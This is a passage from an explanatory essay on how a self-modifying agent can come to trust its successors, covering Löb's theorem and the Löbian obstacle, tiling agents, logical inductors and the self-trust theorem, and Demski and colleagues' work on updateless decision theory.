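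Keeping a commitment can be much more expensive than $1,000. In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher who can predict an agent's behaviour threatens to let a computer virus crash the market unless the agent pays $100 million. The crash would cost the agent at least $150 million, and the researcher will release the virus only if he expects the agent to pay. Under causal theory, the agent should pay once the virus is out, so the researcher releases it. Suppose his predictions are 99 per cent reliable and the crash would cost exactly $150 million. An agent that would pay expects to lose 0.99 × $100 million = $99 million, while one that would refuse expects to lose 0.01 × $150 million = $1.5 million. It is clearly worth becoming an agent that refuses. But one time in a hundred, the successor will face the virus anyway, and keeping the commitment will then cost it $50 million more than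 paying would.

The present agent foresaw that possibility and accepted it, so the successor can't object that its predecessor overlooked something. It could fairly object if it had learned something for which the predecessor would have wanted an exception, for example that the researcher was bluffing and the virus was harmless, or, in the noon case, that the machine had broken down and never scanned anyone. Learning that the closed box is full or that the virus is real doesn't justify an objection, because the commitment was meant to hold in those circumstances.

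Once the prediction has been made, this distinction won't change the choice of a successor that still follows causal decision theory. An agent that needs its successor to keep a commitment should therefore remove the option of breaking it, or give the successor a rule under which keeping it is rational, rather than rely on the successor's loyalty.

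## Trusting a successor whose reasoning cannot be checked in advance

The agents in the earlier sections could be unsure about water, arrival times and sealed boxes, but not about mathematics. The probability axioms require credence 1 in any claim that has to be true, so an agent that obeys them is certain of every theorem, unlike real agents. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, while anyone else has to do a long calculation to find out.

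A successor with a faster processor or better methods of proof may reach conclusions that the agent building it never could. The agent then can't check the successor's reasoning line by line in advance, and has to decide whether to approve the successor's way of reasoning in general. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. The word "Vingean" refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

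An online article, also titled *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of the people who built the chess computer Deep Blue. They couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which justified an abstract belief that it was playing to win. Similarly, a maker might be able to show that its successor will find water wherever it drills, even if the maker doesn't know where that will be. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent knows what each modification would do.

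### Two principles called "reflection"

Van Fraassen's Reflection is about credences. Logicians use the term "reflection principle" for a claim about proofs. A *theory*, in their sense, is a set of axioms and rules of proof, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. The reflection principle for a theory T is that whatever T proves is true. Logicians write it as a list, with one entry for every claim X:

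If T proves X, then X.

Van Fraassen's principle connects what an agent believes now with what it will believe later. The logician's principle mentions no agent, time or probability, but a maker that relies on proof seems to need it, because without it the maker can't infer X from "my successor will have proved X". An agent can satisfy van Fraassen's principle for beliefs about wells and coin tosses without inconsistency, but no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove the logician's principle for itself.

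### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a formal theory T includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T proves X. So T can prove that its own proofs of X are sound only if X is already one of its theorems.

A short proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

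1. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X".
2. Let T* be T with the extra axiom that X is false. T* then proves that T doesn't prove X.
3. If T doesn't prove X, adding the denial of X to T can't produce a contradiction. T* contains enough arithmetic to show this, so T* proves that T* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T* must therefore be inconsistent. So T contradicts the denial of X, which means that T proves X.

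Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explained what this means for self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). To restate their argument, suppose a maker drills at a plot only after proving in T that there is water under it, and is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule.

1. The maker needs a proof in T that there is water under every plot the successor will drill.
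2. From the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will drill at a plot only if T proves that there is water there. It can't tell which plots those will be.
3. It therefore has to get from "T proves that there is water under this plot" to "there is water under this plot", for every plot the successor might choose. Each of these steps is an entry in the reflection principle for T.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves such an entry only if it already proves that there is water under that plot.

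The maker could therefore approve the successor only if T already proved that there is water under every plot in reach. If T also proved that one of those plots was dry, T would be inconsistent. The maker can't exclude the dry plots by proving that T will never prove there is water under them, because a theory that proves some statement is unprovable in it also proves its own consistency.

If T's axioms are true, the successor will still never drill a dry hole, and the maker relies on those same axioms whenever it drills. If the successor handed over its proof about plot 7, the maker could repeat each step and reach the conclusion itself. For any one plot, the maker could also vouch in advance for all proofs of up to a million lines by checking every possible proof up to that length, but this would mean doing all of the successor's work and more.

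### Successors that prove less

The maker can avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem by using a stronger theory than its successor uses. Let T_0 be the basic theory, let T_1 be T_0 plus the principle that whatever T_0 proves is true, and let each later theory extend the one before it in the same way.

| Theory the maker uses | Principle added to the basic axioms | Successors it can approve |
|---|---|---|
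| T_0 | none | none on this ground |
| T_1 | whatever T_0 proves is true | those that use T_0 |
| T_2 | whatever T_1 proves is true | those that use T_1 or T_0 |
| T_ω | whatever any numbered theory proves is true | those that use any numbered theory |

A maker that uses T_100 can have at most 100 generations of successors approved in this way. One that uses T_ω doesn't have to fix the number beforehand, since it can give its first successor, say, T_1,000,000. But each generation must still use a weaker theory than the last, and the sequence always ends, which is an awkward restriction for an agent that aims to become better at mathematics.

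Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, a construction that replaces the count with a symbol for an unspecified whole number. Maker and successor can then use the same theory, and the sequence needn't end after a known number of steps. However, the maker accepts the successor's conclusions only with that number reduced by one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that such technical methods only partly solved the underlying problem.

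Yudkowsky's *procrastination paradox* shows a benefit of the decreasing count. An agent has to press a button at some time, and it doesn't matter when. Suppose each day's agent could approve the next day's agent without restriction. Today's agent could reason that tomorrow's agent will act only if it proves that the button eventually gets pressed, and that whatever tomorrow's agent proves is true. Today's agent could therefore leave the button alone. Each later agent could reason the same way, and none would ever press it. If each successor has to use a weaker theory, the agent that reaches T_0 can't rely on a successor and has to press the button itself.

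### Checking or testing each change

Instead of giving general approval, the maker could demand a proof for each change. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifications carry proofs, so that we can prove properties even of systems that rewrite themselves. ("Reflection" has a third meaning here, a system's ability to inspect and modify itself.) Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a slow maker can check the work of a fast successor. The drawback is that the checker must stay in place. Suppose a modification replaces it with a new checker that uses the same theory. If the maker approves the new checker on the ground that whatever it accepts is true, the obstacle from Löb's theorem returns.

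*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, examines recent coding agents that edit their own code. These agents favour modifications that score well on software engineering benchmarks, on the assumption that such versions will also produce the best further modifications. The paper finds a mismatch between a version's score and its ability to produce good modifications, and proposes judging a version by how well its descendants perform. This is better evidence about a line of successors than one version's score, but the agent gets it only after allowing some of those descendants to exist.

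### Logical inductors

A different approach gives up certainty. A maker can be very confident in its successor's reasoning without a proof that it is correct. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that has credences about mathematics and revises them every day as it calculates. As in the Dutch book arguments, they treat each credence as a price at which the reasoner will buy or sell, in this case for a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction publishes theorems one by one. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that follows an efficient strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from its prices. ("Efficient" means that a program can work out each day's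 trades in polynomial time, meaning that the time required grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of the day.)

The logical induction criterion weakens the requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent. It rules out Dutch books only by bookmakers with limited computing power, because a bookmaker who knew every theorem could always take money from an agent that had yet to work them out. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this criterion. For example, if there is no quick way to predict distant digits of π, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 0.1 to each such digit being a 7, long before it can calculate the digit.

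A logical inductor also learns to trust theories that it can't prove consistent. For any computable limit on proof length, however fast it grows from day to day, the inductor becomes almost certain that no proof within that day's limit derives a contradiction from the axioms of arithmetic. It never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent without any limit, since both that claim and its denial are compatible with the axioms. It can learn to trust a theory stronger than its own in the same way, which the agent with T_100 could not do.

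Garrabrant and colleagues admit these results alone are unimpressive, since one could match them by assuming that every theory is consistent until somebody finds a contradiction. But the inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories that a program can quickly list, often well before anyone could find the contradictions. Even a consistent theory can prove false statements, though. If arithmetic is consistent, so is arithmetic with the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. So a maker that has learned only that its successor's theory is consistent can't accept everything the successor will prove.

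### The self-trust theorem

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor comes to satisfy the weaker form of Reflection, in which current credence equals expected later credence. Roughly, if the inductor regularly expected its price for some kind of claim to rise, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. But the malfunction in the first section showed that an agent can satisfy this form without trusting its successor, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) makes the same point about logical inductors. The agent could take a high later credence as a sign that the claim is false.

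The self-trust theorem excludes this. Let w be a weight that depends on the later credence in X. It is 0 if that credence is at most p, 1 if it is at least p + δ, and rises in a straight line in between. Then, with E_now for the inductor's present expectation and with X counting as 1 if true and 0 if false:

E_now(X × w) ≥ p × E_now(w), apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time

If the weight jumped from 0 to 1 at p, this would mean that the inductor's credence in X, conditional on its later credence being above p, is at least p. This condition is nearly Total Trust applied to credences.

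The theorem uses a gradual weight instead of a sharp threshold because of self-referential claims. Let X be the claim "tomorrow's credence in X will be below 0.5", which Gödel's method lets us construct in arithmetic. If tomorrow's credence in X is above 0.5, X is false. An agent that understands X must therefore have credence 0 in X conditional on its later credence being above 0.5, whereas a theorem with a sharp threshold would require that conditional credence to be at least 0.5.

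The inductor's prices for claims like this approach 0.5. If its expected price for tomorrow is 0.501 and δ is 0.1, the weight is 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01. The left side of the inequality is 0, because X would be false, and the right side is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The gap between the two sides shrinks to 0 as the price approaches 0.5. With a sharp threshold, the weight would be 1 and the gap would stay at 0.5, however close the price came to 0.5.

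We can use a related theorem to see how close the inductor comes to Reflection itself. In that theorem, the weight can be any suitably continuous function of the later prices, and in the long run

E_now(X × w) ≈ E_now(later credence in X × w)

If the weight w is positive only when the later credence is between 0.39 and 0.41, dividing both sides by E_now(w) shows that the inductor's credence in X, given a later credence in that range, will also be between 0.39 and 0.41, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. This holds only if the expected weight doesn't also shrink to zero. The inductor therefore satisfies an approximate version of Reflection, in which the range can be as narrow as one likes but can't have zero width. No reasoner could do much better, because the self-referential claim is certainly false given a later credence of exactly 0.6.

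### What self-trust leaves out

These results describe the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical and that they have only poor bounds on how fast its beliefs improve. On any particular day, the inductor may be badly wrong about its later credences.

More importantly for an agent facing a modification, the theorem covers later credences only if they come from the same process as the present ones. It no longer applies if somebody replaces that process. Even if the process stays in place, a temporary fault could leave the agent with absurd credences tomorrow without violating the theorem, because a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days.

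A fever that returned often enough would be different, because an efficient trader could learn to predict it and profit from the prices. An agent subject to such fevers therefore isn't a logical inductor, so the result doesn't show that it should trust itself. Like the conditions of Qualified Reflection, the trading requirement limits the result to agents whose later beliefs deserve some trust.

An inductor could treat a modified successor like any other program and learn from experience how often the successor's announcements turn out to be true. This would require a long record of claims that the inductor could eventually check, and an agent considering a new modification has no such record. *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, lists the general problem of when one logical inductor should trust another as a current research question. In Demski's version, one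 inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI.

The theorem also concerns only beliefs. A logical inductor has no utilities and makes no choices, so its self-trust gives an agent no basis for deciding whether to accept a successor that reasons just as well but would rather help the neighbour.

### Leaving the successor as it is

Demski and colleagues define trust so that it includes choices. A maker trusts a successor if, given the opportunity, it wouldn't prefer to modify the successor, so trust always depends on which modifications are available. A property *tiles* if agents that have it aren't motivated to change it, so it repeats from one successor to the next like a pattern on a floor.

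An agent that follows Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before receiving any information. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100 provided you would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, but before the toss, the expected value of being someone who would pay is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. An updateless agent pays. It already acts as it would have bound itself to act, so it lacks one common motive for rewriting itself.

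The theory tiles easily in a version where the agent chooses one plan covering every situation, provided that rewards depend only on how the agent behaves. But Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the successor has nothing left to decide. Also, no powerful agent could choose its responses to all situations in one calculation.

They are more interested in a version that makes each choice separately, without knowing what its other choices will be. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, it presses a red or a green button twice, forgetting its first choice before it makes the second. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If its credence that it presses green on the other occasion is less than 1/3, pressing red has the higher expected payoff, and it may end up with $5 instead of $10.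 It would then have reason to modify itself.

The main theorem gives conditions under which the maker has no reason to rewrite its successor. Suppose the maker could rewrite its successor to drill in the north tomorrow. If only behaviour matters, this is worth as much as leaving the successor alone and learning that it will drill in the north anyway. The maker expects its successor to choose the best option by the maker's own standard. Forcing a particular choice therefore can't be better than letting the successor choose, even though the maker doesn't know what it will choose.

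The argument needs strong assumptions. Each modification may change only one later choice and may not cause further modifications. The agent must expect its choices to be well coordinated. It must also estimate the value of its successor's best choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they admit that it almost defeats the purpose of reasoning about a successor the agent can't predict. The theorem relies on this assumption about the agent's own estimates instead of requiring a proof that the successor's reasoning is sound.

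*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a draft that takes up their theorem, tries to relax this assumption. If the maker's estimate can be wrong by up to ε, no modification will look better than the best alternative by more than ε. This bound applies to a single choice, so it doesn't conflict with the growing losses Tětek and colleagues found over many steps. The draft also argues that, under further conditions, the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. But large errors can still happen occasionally while the average shrinks, and a single permanent modification could do lasting damage. Demski and colleagues note that an agent can't learn how good such modifications are, because it never sees all their consequences.

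Demski and colleagues would like to combine their theorem with logical induction, but the two don't fit well. An updateless agent honours the commitments that its earliest beliefs would have favoured, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The agent would have to use its later calculations without giving up the commitments that benefit it. They illustrate this with a version of the coin example in which the coin is biased and you see some practice tosses. If the predictor takes those tosses into account too, you should use them, and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If it averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them. They don't yet know how to make an agent treat the results of its own calculations in this way.

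The 2025 theorem also assumes that the maker knows which actions are modifications and is certain that they will work. Demski reports in *understanding trust project update* (2026) that a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops this assumption and lets every action have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. He calls the change an incremental improvement.
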